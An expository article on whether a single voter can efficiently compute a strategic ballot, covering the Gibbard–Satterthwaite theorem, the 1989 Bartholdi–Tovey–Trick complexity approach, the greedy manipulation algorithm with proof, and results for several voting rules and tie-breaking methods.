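# Can a single voter compute how to manipulate an election? Complexity results, easy cases and partial information

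## What is the manipulation problem, and how is its difficulty measured?

In many elections, voters rank the candidates and a voting rule uses the rankings to pick a winner. Under every reasonable rule of this kind, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a ranking that differs from her real one. Social choice theorists, who study methods of making group decisions, call this manipulation or strategic voting, and they don't mean it as a criticism. For example, a supporter of a small party manipulates in this sense when she votes for the less bad of two large ones.

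Since the late 1980s, researchers have also studied the narrower question of how much computation a voter needs to find the ballot that serves her best. If the amount is small, anyone with a laptop and good information can exploit the voting rule, but if it is enormous, the rule's weakness may seldom matter in practice.

### Ballots, profiles and six rules

A ballot here is a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties, and the list of all ballots is a profile. The running example is an election with four candidates, a, b, c and d, and four voters. Three of the voters cast these ballots, best candidate first:

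- a b c d
- a c b d
- d b a c

The fourth voter is the manipulator, meaning the one voter who may cast a ballot that differs from her true ranking. Her truthful ballot, from best to worst, is b a c d. Ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate.

Who wins depends on the voting rule. Plurality, veto and Borda are all scoring rules, which give each place on the ballot a fixed number of points and elect the candidate with the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Veto gives one point for every place except last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Under Borda, the points fall by one with each place, so with four candidates they are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

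The Copeland and maximin rules compare candidates in pairs, and the candidate whom more voters rank above the other wins the contest. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of contests it wins minus the number it loses. Some writers instead give one point for a win and half a point for a tie, which elects the same candidate. A candidate's maximin score is the number of voters who rank it above its opponent in the contest where that number is smallest. Under both rules, the candidate with the highest score wins.

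The single transferable vote (STV), whose single-winner form is also called instant-runoff voting, proceeds in rounds. In each round, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each ballot with that candidate on top passes to its next remaining candidate. This repeats until one candidate is left.

With the truthful ballot included, the six rules give these scores:

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Winner | Could another ballot from the fourth voter elect b? |
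|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a | no |
| Veto | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | a, on the tie-break | yes |
| Borda | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | a | yes |
| Copeland | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | a, on the tie-break | yes |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | a, on the tie-break | no |
| STV (first places in round one) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a, on the tie-break | no |

The STV count takes three rounds. Candidate c has no first places and drops out first. Candidates b and d then tie with one first place each. Ties favour the earlier letter, so d drops out and its ballot passes to b. Candidates a and b now have two ballots each, and a wins the tie.

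In the Borda row, the other three voters give a 7 points, b 5, c 3 and d 3. The fourth voter's truthful ballot adds 3 points to b and 2 to a, so a wins by 9 to 8. If she instead submits b c d a, moving her real second choice to the bottom, b has 8 points, a 7, c 5 and d 4. Her favourite, b, now wins, although she misstated only her preferences among the other three candidates. Of the 24 possible ballots, only b c d a and b d c a elect b.

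The ballot b c d a also elects b under veto and under Copeland. Under plurality, maximin and STV, no ballot of hers elects b. So a lie that helps a voter under one rule may be useless under another, on the same profile.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No acceptable voting rule guarantees that a voter can never gain by lying about their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the first proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, a discussion paper of October 1974 that appeared in a journal the following year. The two worked independently, according to Demuynck's university lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026).

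The theorem concerns rules that always return exactly one winner, leave nothing to chance, and accept any ranking from any voter, in elections with at least three candidates. In the version of the computer scientists Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter of 2016, every such rule has at least one of three properties:

- It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins at every profile.
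- It is imposing: there is some candidate who wins at no profile whatever.
- It is manipulable: at some profile, some voter gets a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

Hardly anyone would accept a voting rule that has a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so the remaining rules can all be manipulated. Gibbard derived this result from a broader one about game forms, his term for games with outcomes but no payoffs. Only trivial game forms guarantee every player, whatever their preferences, a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. Replacing ranked ballots with another kind of ballot would therefore not solve the problem.

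The word "some" in the third property matters because a rule that a voter cannot manipulate in one election may be manipulable in another. The fourth voter in the example above cannot manipulate plurality, but Conitzer and Walsh show that plurality is manipulable with an example of only three voters. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 truly prefers c to b and b to a. If everyone is truthful, the three candidates tie and the alphabetical tie-break elects a, the worst result for voter 3. If she ranks b first instead, b wins.

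Each condition also suggests a possible way to avoid manipulation. With only two candidates, majority voting is safe, since nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. Restricting preferences can also work. Suppose the options lie on a line, like tax rates, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, we can order them by their favourites and elect the middle voter's favourite, and no one has reason to lie. But nobody can make voters have preferences of this kind, and rejecting the ballots that don't fit forces those voters to misreport.

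Lotteries offer only a limited way around the theorem. In 1977, Gibbard extended it to rules that use them and showed that the only ones safe from manipulation are mixtures of rules in which a single voter's ballot counts and rules in which only two candidates can win. For example, a rule can draw a random voter and elect her favourite, or draw two random candidates and hold a majority vote between them. Some rules that return a set of winners are also safe under certain assumptions about how voters compare sets. But most elections need a single winner, and the impossibility results apply again once there is a method for choosing one from the set.

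Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about manipulation, though they mention that Dowding and Hees argued in 2008 that democrats need not. A candidate whom most voters like may lose because everyone expects her to lose, and the result will then hide how much support she had, which misleads voters and parties at the next election. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than the rest. The effort people put into voting strategically is also wasted from the group's point of view, even when each of them is right to make it.

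### The proposal of 1989

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that there is some profile in which a voter can gain by lying. Their theorem leaves open how many profiles allow this and how a voter who faces one can find the right lie. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) took up the second question by treating a voting rule as an algorithm that takes in ballots and outputs winners. It proposed that a good rule should be "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that anyone can work out the winner quickly, while a would-be manipulator faces a computation too long to finish.

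They modeled their approach on cryptography, where the sender and intended recipient of a message have an easy task and an eavesdropper has a hard one. By the theorem, the rule would still be manipulable in principle, but it might not be in practice.

To make this precise they needed an exact question. They called it "Existence of a Winning Preference", and the later literature calls it the manipulation problem. For a given voting rule it reads:

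> Given: the candidates, including a target candidate, and the ballots of all the other voters.
> Question: is there a ballot that makes the target candidate win when added to these?

Each voting rule has its own manipulation problem, so the problem may be easy for Borda but hard for another rule. The answer is only yes or no, and the ballot that makes the target win may be the truthful one. In the example under Borda, the answer is yes for a, who wins with the truthful ballot, and yes for b. It is no for c and d, who can each reach at most 6 points, while a always has at least 7.

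A real voter would rather know the best result she can get than whether she can elect one named candidate. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the two questions are equivalent. She can go through the candidates in her true order of preference, asking whether she can elect each one, and the first yes gives the best candidate she can elect. In the example she starts with b, gets a yes and stops. With *m* candidates she asks at most *m* times, so if each answer can be computed quickly, the whole search is fast. Conversely, a voter who has found the best candidate she can elect also knows whether her favourite can win.

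The problem also assumes that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballots, which no ordinary voter does. Bartholdi and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately. They wanted to protect elections against the strongest possible attacker, and if a manipulator with perfect information cannot find a ballot that works, one who has to guess is no better off. Nurmi had earlier proposed grading voting rules by how much information a manipulator needs. Bartholdi and colleagues instead assumed she had the information and measured the time it takes to process.

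Conitzer and Walsh state the argument formally. Knowing the other ballots with certainty is a special case of having probabilities for them, so if manipulation is hard with certainty, the general problem is at least as hard. But a fast method for a voter who knows every other ballot does not show that a voter with only an opinion poll has one too.

Researchers have since varied the question along several lines, and the answers often differ:

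- The manipulator may want to block a candidate instead of electing one; the first task is the destructive version of the problem, the second the constructive one.
- The target may have to win alone, or a shared first place may be enough. Under maximin in the example, b shares the top score with a but cannot beat it, so the answer is yes for a shared victory and no for a sole one.
- One voter may act by herself, or a coalition of several may coordinate their ballots.
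- All votes may count equally, or they may carry weights, as in a shareholders' meeting, where a vote of weight 5 counts as five identical ballots.

### P, NP and reductions

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how many steps an algorithm needs to solve it as the input grows. They usually count the steps for the slowest input of each size, called the worst case. They consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. To find the Borda winner, for instance, one adds up one number per candidate per ballot, which takes polynomial time.

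The obvious way to solve the manipulation problem is to try every ballot and work out the winner each time. Four candidates give 24 possible ballots and ten give 3,628,800, which a laptop can check easily. Twenty candidates give about 2.4 × 10^18, which would take 77 years to check at a billion ballots per second. The number of ballots grows faster than any fixed power of the number of candidates, so this method is not polynomial. Whether the problem is in P depends on whether some faster method runs in polynomial time.

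Bartholdi and colleagues pointed out that if the number of candidates stays small while the number of voters grows, trying every ballot is formally efficient for any rule whose winner can be computed quickly. Under such rules, a single manipulator's problem can be hard in this sense only when the number of candidates grows, so a four-way race for mayor is never a hard case.

NP is the class of problems for which one can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right piece of evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the idea with a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check once someone has filled it in. For the manipulation problem the evidence is a ballot. Anyone who doubts that b can win the Borda election can take the ballot b c d a, add up the points and see. The manipulation problem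 is therefore in NP for every rule whose winner one can compute in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", and not for "non-polynomial"; every problem in P is also in NP.)

Some problems in NP seem to have no shortcut. One that comes up often in the study of voting is exact cover by 3-sets, in which one is given a set of elements and a list of triples of them, and must decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. For the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6}, the answer is yes, because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} form a cover. Without {4,5,6}, the answer is no. A list this short is easy to check by hand, but with 60 elements and 100 triples there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose the twenty triples that a cover needs, and nobody knows a method that avoids a very long search on every such list.

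A reduction compares the difficulty of two problems by quickly translating every case of one into a case of the other that has the same answer. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. We can translate this into the task of finding 300 users among whom no two are friends by drawing up a new network in which two people are friends exactly when they were not friends before. A group of mutual friends in the old network is a group of mutual strangers in the new one, and vice versa. So anyone with a fast method for finding strangers also has a fast method for finding friends, which means that finding strangers is at least as hard.

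To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the other way around. For voting, this means turning an arbitrary list of triples into an election in which the target candidate can win if and only if an exact cover exists. A fast algorithm for manipulation would then also quickly determine whether there is an exact cover.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Exact cover by 3-sets is NP-complete, as is the problem of the 300 friends when the size of the group is part of the input. Fortnow puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. Since they all reduce to one another, a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all, and P would equal NP.

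Whether P equals NP is still an open question, though AI systems have been rapidly settling other famous open problems. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes the two classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Another complexity theorist, Aaronson (2026), put his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He was writing in late November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and he thought a proof of the conjecture itself might come soon. If P did equal NP, the manipulation problem would be in P for every rule whose winner can be computed quickly, and the protection that Bartholdi and colleagues had in mind would be gone, at least formally.

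Calling a problem NP-hard means that nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for it, and that none exists unless P equals NP. The 1989 paper, like many textbooks, also associates intractable problems with exponential time, in which the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor each time the input grows by one unit. That description has recently become unsafe. The Exponential Time Hypothesis conjectured that exponential time is needed for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, the number of variables. That is still far from polynomial, and it has had no practical effect so far. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same month, and Szeider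 calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit into a computer.

A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not guarantee that a particular manipulator will struggle. Fortnow stresses that P and NP could differ even if existing programs handle the cases people care about perfectly well. Bartholdi and colleagues knew this and said they would have preferred a rule that is reliably hard to manipulate, but they thought the theory of their day could not establish such a result.

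They showed that the manipulation problem is in P for plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland, using a procedure that fills in the ballot one place at a time. They proved it NP-complete for a variant of Copeland that chess federations used to break ties in tournaments.

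## When does filling a ballot one place at a time work?

The easy results of 1989 rely on a procedure that Bartholdi and colleagues named Greedy-Manipulation. It fills the manipulator's ballot from the top down and never changes a place it has filled. Computer scientists call a method greedy if it takes whatever looks acceptable at each step without looking ahead. Greedy methods fail on many problems because an early choice spoils a later one. A short proof shows that this cannot happen for a large family of voting rules.

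### The algorithm

The input consists of the ballots of all the other voters and a target candidate.

1. Put the target in first place.
2. Look for a candidate who can take the next free place without stopping the target from winning. If there is one, put that candidate there. If there are several, any of them will do.
3. If there is none, stop and report that no ballot elects the target.
4. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the ballot is full.

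In the same four-candidate election under Borda, let b be the target. The other three ballots give a 7 points, b 5, c 3 and d 3, and first place on the manipulator's ballot lifts b to 8. Second place is worth 2 points. It would take a to 9, ahead of b, so the algorithm can't put a there. It would take c or d only to 5, so the algorithm can choose either. Suppose it chooses c. Third place is worth 1 point, which would tie a with b on 8, and the alphabetical tie-break would elect a. Candidate d would have only 4 points there, so d goes third and a goes last. The finished ballot, b c d a, elects b by 8 points to a's 7. Choosing d for second place would have produced b d c a, the only other ballot that elects b.

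With c as the target, the algorithm puts c first, bringing its total to 6 points, and can safely put d second with 5. Neither remaining candidate can go third, because a would have 8 points, and b would have 6 and beat c on the tie-break. The algorithm therefore reports failure after trying only one of the six ways to order the candidates below c. This is correct, since c can have at most 6 points and a always has at least 7.

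### The two conditions

Deciding in step 2 whether a can go second requires knowing a's score, but most of the ballot is still blank. The theorem of Bartholdi and colleagues covers rules for which a's score doesn't depend on how the rest of the ballot is filled in.

Keep the other voters' ballots fixed. Write S(P, x) for the score of candidate x when the manipulator casts the ballot P, and B(P, x) for the set of candidates who stand below x on P. The theorem requires two properties:

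- Responsiveness: the candidates with the highest score win. In symbols, x wins with P exactly when S(P, x) ≥ S(P, y) for every other candidate y.
- Monotonicity: a candidate's score never falls when the set of candidates below it grows. In symbols, if B(P, x) ⊆ B(P′, x), then S(P, x) ≤ S(P′, x).

Monotonicity implies that x's score doesn't depend on the order of the candidates below x or the order of those above. If two ballots have the same set of candidates below x, each set contains the other, so neither ballot can give x a lower score than the other, and the two scores are equal.

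When the algorithm considers x for the next free place, every candidate without a place would stand below x. The algorithm can therefore compute x's score by filling in the remaining places in any order, and the score will be the same however it later fills them. The target's score is fixed as soon as the target goes on top.

Monotonicity also explains why the algorithm never needs to undo a choice. A candidate who can safely be ranked second can also safely be ranked third or fourth, because fewer candidates are then below. In the Borda example, d could still safely be placed third after c was placed second.

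Conitzer and Walsh call these requirements the BTT conditions, after Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, and include the requirement that the rule run in polynomial time. Their version of monotonicity compares profiles that may differ in every voter's ballot, but the proof needs it only for changes to the manipulator's own ballot.

### The proof

If the algorithm completes a ballot, the target wins. Each candidate passed the test when the algorithm placed it, and neither its score nor the target's has changed since, so no candidate outscores the target.

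It remains to show that when the algorithm reports failure, no ballot would have worked. Call the target t, and let U be the set of candidates without a place when the algorithm stops. Suppose that, in spite of the report, some ballot P′ elects t. Let u be the member of U who stands highest on P′. Now take the algorithm's unfinished ballot, put u in the next free place, and add the rest of U below u in any order. Call this ballot P. Then:

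- S(P, u) ≤ S(P′, u). The candidates below u on P are the other members of U. They all stand below u on P′ as well, because u is the highest of them there. So B(P, u) ⊆ B(P′, u), and monotonicity gives the inequality.
- S(P′, u) ≤ S(P′, t), because t wins with P′.
- S(P′, t) ≤ S(P, t). Everyone else stands below t on P, so t has at least as many candidates below it there as on P′, and monotonicity applies again.

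Put together, these give

> S(P, u) ≤ S(P′, u) ≤ S(P′, t) ≤ S(P, t).

So u does not outscore t from the next free place, and the algorithm could have put u there. But the algorithm stopped because no member of U could go there. This is a contradiction, so the ballot P′ does not exist.

The 1989 theorem counts the target as a winner even if it only shares the top score. *Ties Matter*, by Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, describes the small change needed when a fixed order, such as the alphabet, breaks ties. A candidate who would win a tie against the target must stay strictly below the target's score, while one who would lose the tie may equal it. The proof still holds because if u would win a tie against t, then t can win with P′ only by having strictly more points than u, and one strict inequality makes the whole chain strict.

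### How long it takes

With *m* candidates, the algorithm tries at most *m* − 1 of them for second place, *m* − 2 for third place, and so on down to one for last place. That is at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 tests, or 6 for four candidates and 190 for twenty, far fewer than the number of possible ballots.

Each test requires the score of one candidate. Under Borda, if the other voters' points are added up beforehand, a test takes one addition and one comparison. Under Copeland and maximin, if the pairwise contests are counted beforehand, a test goes through one candidate's *m* − 1 contests. With twenty candidates, there are at most 190 tests of 19 contests each, or 3,610 lookups. The manipulation problem is in P for any rule that meets the two conditions and whose scores can be computed in polynomial time.

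When a winning ballot exists, Greedy-Manipulation finds it. In *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) observe that the same is true of virtually all polynomial-time results in the field. They also prove that, if factoring large integers is hard, there are voting rules for which a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether one manipulator can elect the target, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the ballot. They constructed these rules for the proof, and the rules in this section don't have this problem.

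### Which rules meet the conditions

Every rule in the running example except STV elects the candidate with the highest score, so they all satisfy responsiveness. The remaining condition to check is monotonicity.

Under a scoring rule such as plurality, veto or Borda, a candidate's score is the points it gets from the other voters plus the points for its place on the manipulator's ballot. The points from the manipulator depend only on how many candidates the manipulator ranks below it, and they never decrease as that number increases.

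For maximin, let V(x, y) be the number of other voters who rank x above y. Each opponent y gives a number, which is V(x, y) + 1 if P ranks y below x and V(x, y) otherwise, and S(P, x) is the smallest of these numbers. Moving one more candidate below x raises one of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the smallest can't fall. Under Copeland, the same extra vote can't worsen x's result against that candidate, and it may turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win.

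In the running example under maximin, the procedure fails only at the last place. With b on top of the ballot, b scores 2. Candidates c and d pass the test for second and third place with scores of 1. Candidate a already scores 2 from the other three ballots, and wins the tie with b even from last place.

For scoring rules, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) show in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem* that the algorithm reduces to sorting. The manipulator puts the target first, then the other candidates from the lowest current score to the highest, so the strongest rivals get the fewest points. In the Borda example, c and d have 3 points each and a has 7, so sorting gives b c d a. They apply the method to coalitions, with members filling in their ballots one after another. It can then miss a combination of ballots that works, and the Borda problem is NP-hard with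 only two manipulators.

A manipulator may also care how far her ballot departs from her real ranking. Obraztsova and Elkind (2012), in *Optimal Manipulation of Voting Rules*, describe a voter whose friends or colleagues roughly know her preferences and might see how she voted. One of their measures of a lie counts the pairs of candidates that the ballot puts in the wrong order. The truthful ballot in the example is b a c d, so b c d a has two pairs in the wrong order and b d c a has three. Greedy-Manipulation may return either, because it accepts any candidate who fits. It also always puts the target on top, even if the target could win from a lower place.

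For scoring rules, Obraztsova and Elkind found a polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest lie. For each possible place for the target, it starts with the other candidates in their true order, goes through them from the top, and moves one down only if its score would otherwise stop the target from winning, and only as far as necessary. In the example, with b first, it has to move a from second place to last, which gives b c d a. Under Copeland and maximin, however, finding the smallest lie is NP-hard, even though finding some lie that works is easy.

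### An example with pairwise contests

Procaccia (2021), in *Strategic Manipulation*, a set of lecture slides, runs the algorithm on an election with five candidates and five voters, in which the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests is elected. With an odd number of voters no contest can end in a tie, so this rule elects the same candidate as Copeland. The other four voters cast these ballots:

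- a b c d e
- b a d e c
- e c b a d
- e c b a d

The fifth voter wants a to win without a tie for the top score. If she ranks a first, a beats c, d and e and loses to b by 3 votes to 2. That gives a 3 wins, so every other candidate must end up with 2 or fewer. The table shows how many contests each remaining candidate would win if she put them in the next free place.

| Ballot so far | b | c | d | e | Next choice |
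|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | c |
| a c | 3 | placed | 1 | 3 | d |
| a c d | 3 | placed | placed | 2 | e |
| a c d e | 2 | placed | placed | placed | b |

The result is the ballot a c d e b. Candidate b is the main obstacle, since b beats a however the fifth voter votes, and would beat everyone if she ranked b second. Before she votes, b is tied 2 to 2 with both c and e, so ranking them above b makes b lose both contests. Candidate a then wins the election with 3 contests won, against 2 each for b, c and e and 1 for d.

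### Mixtures of scores

Combining several rules doesn't necessarily make an election harder to manipulate. Bartholdi and colleagues considered a deliberately complicated score made up of 1/3 of the Borda score, 1/5 of the Copeland score and 2/7 of the maximin score, and it is no harder to manipulate than its parts. Ranking more candidates below x can't lower any of x's three scores, so it can't lower their weighted sum, and the proof applies as before. The argument works for any positive weights.

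In the four-candidate profile, if the manipulator votes truthfully, a scores about 3.97 points under this mixture and b about 3.64, so a wins. If she votes b c d a instead, b still scores 3.64 but a drops to 3.10, so b wins. She could not have elected b under maximin alone.

The same holds for any other increasing function of monotone scores, including a rule that elects the winner by one score and breaks ties by another. For example, a rule that breaks Copeland ties by Borda score is also easy to manipulate.

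### When one candidate's score depends on the order of the others

Second-order Copeland, a variant from chess tournaments, also combines scores, but across candidates. A candidate's second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the opponents it beats. In the five-candidate election, we can count wins instead of full Copeland scores because each candidate takes part in the same number of contests. To see what goes wrong, suppose the second-order score alone decides the election.

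With the ballot a c d e b, candidate a beats c, d and e, who have 2, 1 and 2 wins, so a's second-order score is 5. Candidate c beats b and d, who have 2 wins and 1 win, so c scores 3. Moving b from last place to third changes the ballot to a c b d e. Candidates a and c stay in place with the same candidates below them, but b now beats e, so b has 3 wins and e has 1. The score of a falls to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 because a beats e, and the score of c rises to 3 + 1 = 4 because c beats b.

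This means the test in step 2 has no definite answer, because whether c can be placed second without stopping a from winning depends on how the blank places are filled. One way of filling them leaves c two points behind a, and another leaves the two candidates level.

The proof fails for the same reason, since two of its three inequalities rest on monotonicity. One of these, S(P′, t) ≤ S(P, t), expresses the idea that the top place is always best for the target. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that putting the target on top can help its rivals under second-order Copeland. In the example, b beats a on every ballot, so each extra contest that a wins also adds to b's score. The algorithm's first step can also be a mistake under STV, where the target sometimes wins only if the manipulator puts a different candidate on top.

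The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for manipulation to be easy, so if a rule violates monotonicity, some other algorithm may still solve its manipulation problem in polynomial time.

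## Which other rules are easy, and do ties change the answer?

Greedy-Manipulation works when a candidate's score stays the same however the manipulator fills in the rest of her ballot. Knockout tournaments and multi-round elections have no such score. Several of them are still easy to manipulate, though each needs its own argument.

### The cup

Under the cup, a bracket pairs off the candidates, the winner of each pairwise contest moves on, and the winner of the final wins the election. Voters know the bracket in advance and submit their rankings only once. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that the manipulation problem for the cup is in P. Their algorithm works from the first matches up to the final, listing for each match the candidates who could win it under some ballot. A candidate is listed if it could reach that match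 and could beat at least one of its possible opponents there.

In the earlier five-candidate election, one of the other four voters ranked the candidates a b c d e, one ranked them b a d e c, and two ranked them e c b a d. These votes already settle five of the ten pairwise contests: b beats a and d, a and c beat d, and e beats c. The fifth voter decides the other five. In one possible schedule, d plays e, the winner plays b, and the winner of that match plays the winner of a against c in the final.

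- Either d or e can win the first match.
- Either b or e can win the second, since d always loses to b.
- Either a or c can win the third.
- Candidate a can win the final against e but not against b.

So a can win the cup, but only if e knocks out b before the final. The ballot a c e d b achieves this. The ballot a b c d e also ranks a first, but with it b reaches the final and beats a.

The lists are correct because the manipulator can combine ballots that work for different halves of the bracket. Suppose one ballot takes the target t through its half, another takes h through the other half, and t can beat h with her vote. The matches within a half depend only on how the ballot orders that half's candidates, so she can copy the order of t's half from the first ballot and the order of h's half from the second, and put all of t's half on top. Both candidates then reach the final, where her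 ballot supports t. Any two candidates can meet in only one match, so with *m* candidates, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 checks are enough once the contests have been counted. The argument also covers coalitions whose members' votes carry different weights, but not a cup whose organisers draw the bracket after the voting.

### Plurality with runoff

Under plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first places go to a runoff, and the one whom more voters rank above the other wins. A ballot affects the result only through its top candidate and which finalist it ranks higher. Once the manipulator has chosen her top candidate, she can do no better than to rank the target as high as possible. With *m* candidates, she therefore has only *m* ballots to try: one with the target first, and *m* − 1 with another candidate first and the target second.

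The manipulator may have to vote for a weaker opponent in the first round to elect her preferred candidate. Suppose four voters cast a c b, three cast b a c and three cast c b a, and she wants a to win. If she ranks a first, b and c tie for the second place in the runoff with three first places each. Alphabetical tie-breaking sends b through, and b beats a by 6 votes to 5. She can elect a only by ranking c first, which sends c to the runoff, where a wins by 7 votes to 4.

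### Bucklin and Schulze

The Bucklin rule counts how many voters rank each candidate first, then how many rank it first or second, and so on, until more than half of the voters are counted for some candidate. The candidate with the highest count in that round wins. Xia and four colleagues proved in 2009 that the manipulation problem for Bucklin is in P. Obraztsova and Elkind's version of the proof uses the idea of a safe place.

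The manipulator ranks the target first, which fixes the round in which the target passes half of the voters and its count in that round. The other ballots fix each rival's counts, apart from the one vote she may add. She can therefore work out the highest place for each rival where it neither passes half before the target does nor overtakes the target in the deciding round. She then only has to check whether she can rank every rival no higher than its limit.

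In the four-candidate election from the start, the other voters cast a b c d, a c b d and d b a c, and three votes make a majority. If the manipulator ranks b first, b reaches three votes in round two. Candidate a already has two votes by then, so the truthful ballot, b a c d, ties a with b, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. Candidates c and d have only one vote each, so either can safely go second. The ballot b c a d elects b by 3 votes to 2.

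The Schulze rule compares candidates by the strength of the paths between them. A path from x to y is a sequence of candidates that begins with x and ends with y. The strength of each step is the number of voters who prefer the earlier candidate to the next one, and the strength of a path is that of its weakest step. A candidate wins if, for every rival, its strongest path to the rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back.

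In the earlier five-candidate election, when the fifth ballot is a c d e b, three voters rank b above a and two rank a above b. But three voters rank a above c, and three rank c above b, so a has a path of strength 3 to b, which matches b's direct path to a. If the fifth voter casts a b c d e instead, c and e both lose to b, and a's strongest path to b falls to 2. Both ballots rank the same candidates below a, so the rule violates the monotonicity condition.

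The manipulator's one vote can strengthen any path by at most 1. If a rival's path to the target is stronger than the target's path back by 2 or more, she can give up at once. Conitzer and Walsh list the remaining cases as solvable in polynomial time for both single voters and coalitions, and credit Parkes and Xia (2012) and Gaspers and colleagues (2013).

### Why the tie-breaking rule is part of the problem

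One voter can overturn only a narrow lead. By changing her Borda ballot, she can shift the gap between two candidates by at most 2(*m* − 1) points, however many people vote. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) states that no single voter can change the outcome of an election that is not tied. Taken literally, this is too strong, because in the Borda example the manipulator turned a 9–8 defeat into an 8–7 win without a tie in either count. Still, the elections in which one voter matters are the ones in which ties are likely, and the tie-breaking rule can decide which ballot is best for her.

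For example, in a veto election with three candidates, the other voters cast b c a, a c b and a b c, so each candidate has one last-place vote. The manipulator's true ranking is b a c. Whichever candidate she ranks last loses, and the other two tie.

| How the tie is broken | Result of b a c (truthful) | Result of b c a | Her better ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier letter wins | a | b | b c a |
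| Later letter wins | b | c | b a c |
| Random tied candidate | a or b, 1/2 each | b or c, 1/2 each | b a c |
| Random ballot decides | a or b, 1/2 each | b with 3/4, c with 1/4 | depends on how much she likes a |

In the last row, someone draws one of the four ballots, and the tied candidate ranked higher on it wins. If the manipulator cares only about b, she should cast b c a for a 3/4 chance that b wins. If she likes a nearly as much as b, the truthful ballot is better because it rules out c. Her ranking alone doesn't determine her best ballot, so researchers who study random tie-breaking assign each candidate a number, called the manipulator's utility, and look for the ballot with the highest expected utility.

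### Drawing the winner from the tied candidates

Obraztsova and colleagues proved that every scoring rule remains easy when a random draw decides among the tied candidates. Their algorithm begins by giving the most points to the candidates with the lowest scores so far, which keeps the winning total as low as any ballot can. Call that total T. The manipulator then has two options:

- She can elect one candidate outright with more than T points. This is possible for every candidate whom a first place would lift above T.
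- She can keep the winning total at T and influence who shares it. She starts with the candidates who reach T on the first ballot. She then goes through the others from the one she likes best downwards, and adds each one she can lift to exactly T, as long as this raises the average utility of the group.

The better of the two results is the best she can do.

Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind report in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* that two pairwise rules, Copeland and maximin, are easy to manipulate with a fixed tie-breaking order but NP-hard to manipulate when ties are broken at random. Maximin is hard even if the manipulator assigns a utility of 0 to the current winner and 1 to every other candidate. Plurality with runoff and Bucklin stay easy.

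Maximin becomes easy again if the manipulator values only one candidate. A rival's maximin score is its worst result against any single opponent. If she ranks an opponent that holds the rival to that result above the rival, the rival's score can't rise. She therefore needs a ranking that puts as many dangerous rivals as possible below such an opponent, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one.

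### Letting a random ballot decide

Other organisations break ties with a randomly drawn ballot, as in the table. Aziz, Gaspers, Mattei and colleagues (2013), in a second paper, *Ties Matter*, note that Debian and Wikimedia use this method with the Schulze rule. One argument for it is that it discourages lying, since the ballot drawn may be the liar's own.

With this method, Borda and Bucklin become NP-hard to manipulate. So does *k*-approval, in which each voter gives one point to each of her top *k* candidates, if *k* can grow with the number of candidates. Plurality, veto, plurality with runoff and *k*-approval for a fixed *k* remain easy. The paper left Copeland and maximin open.

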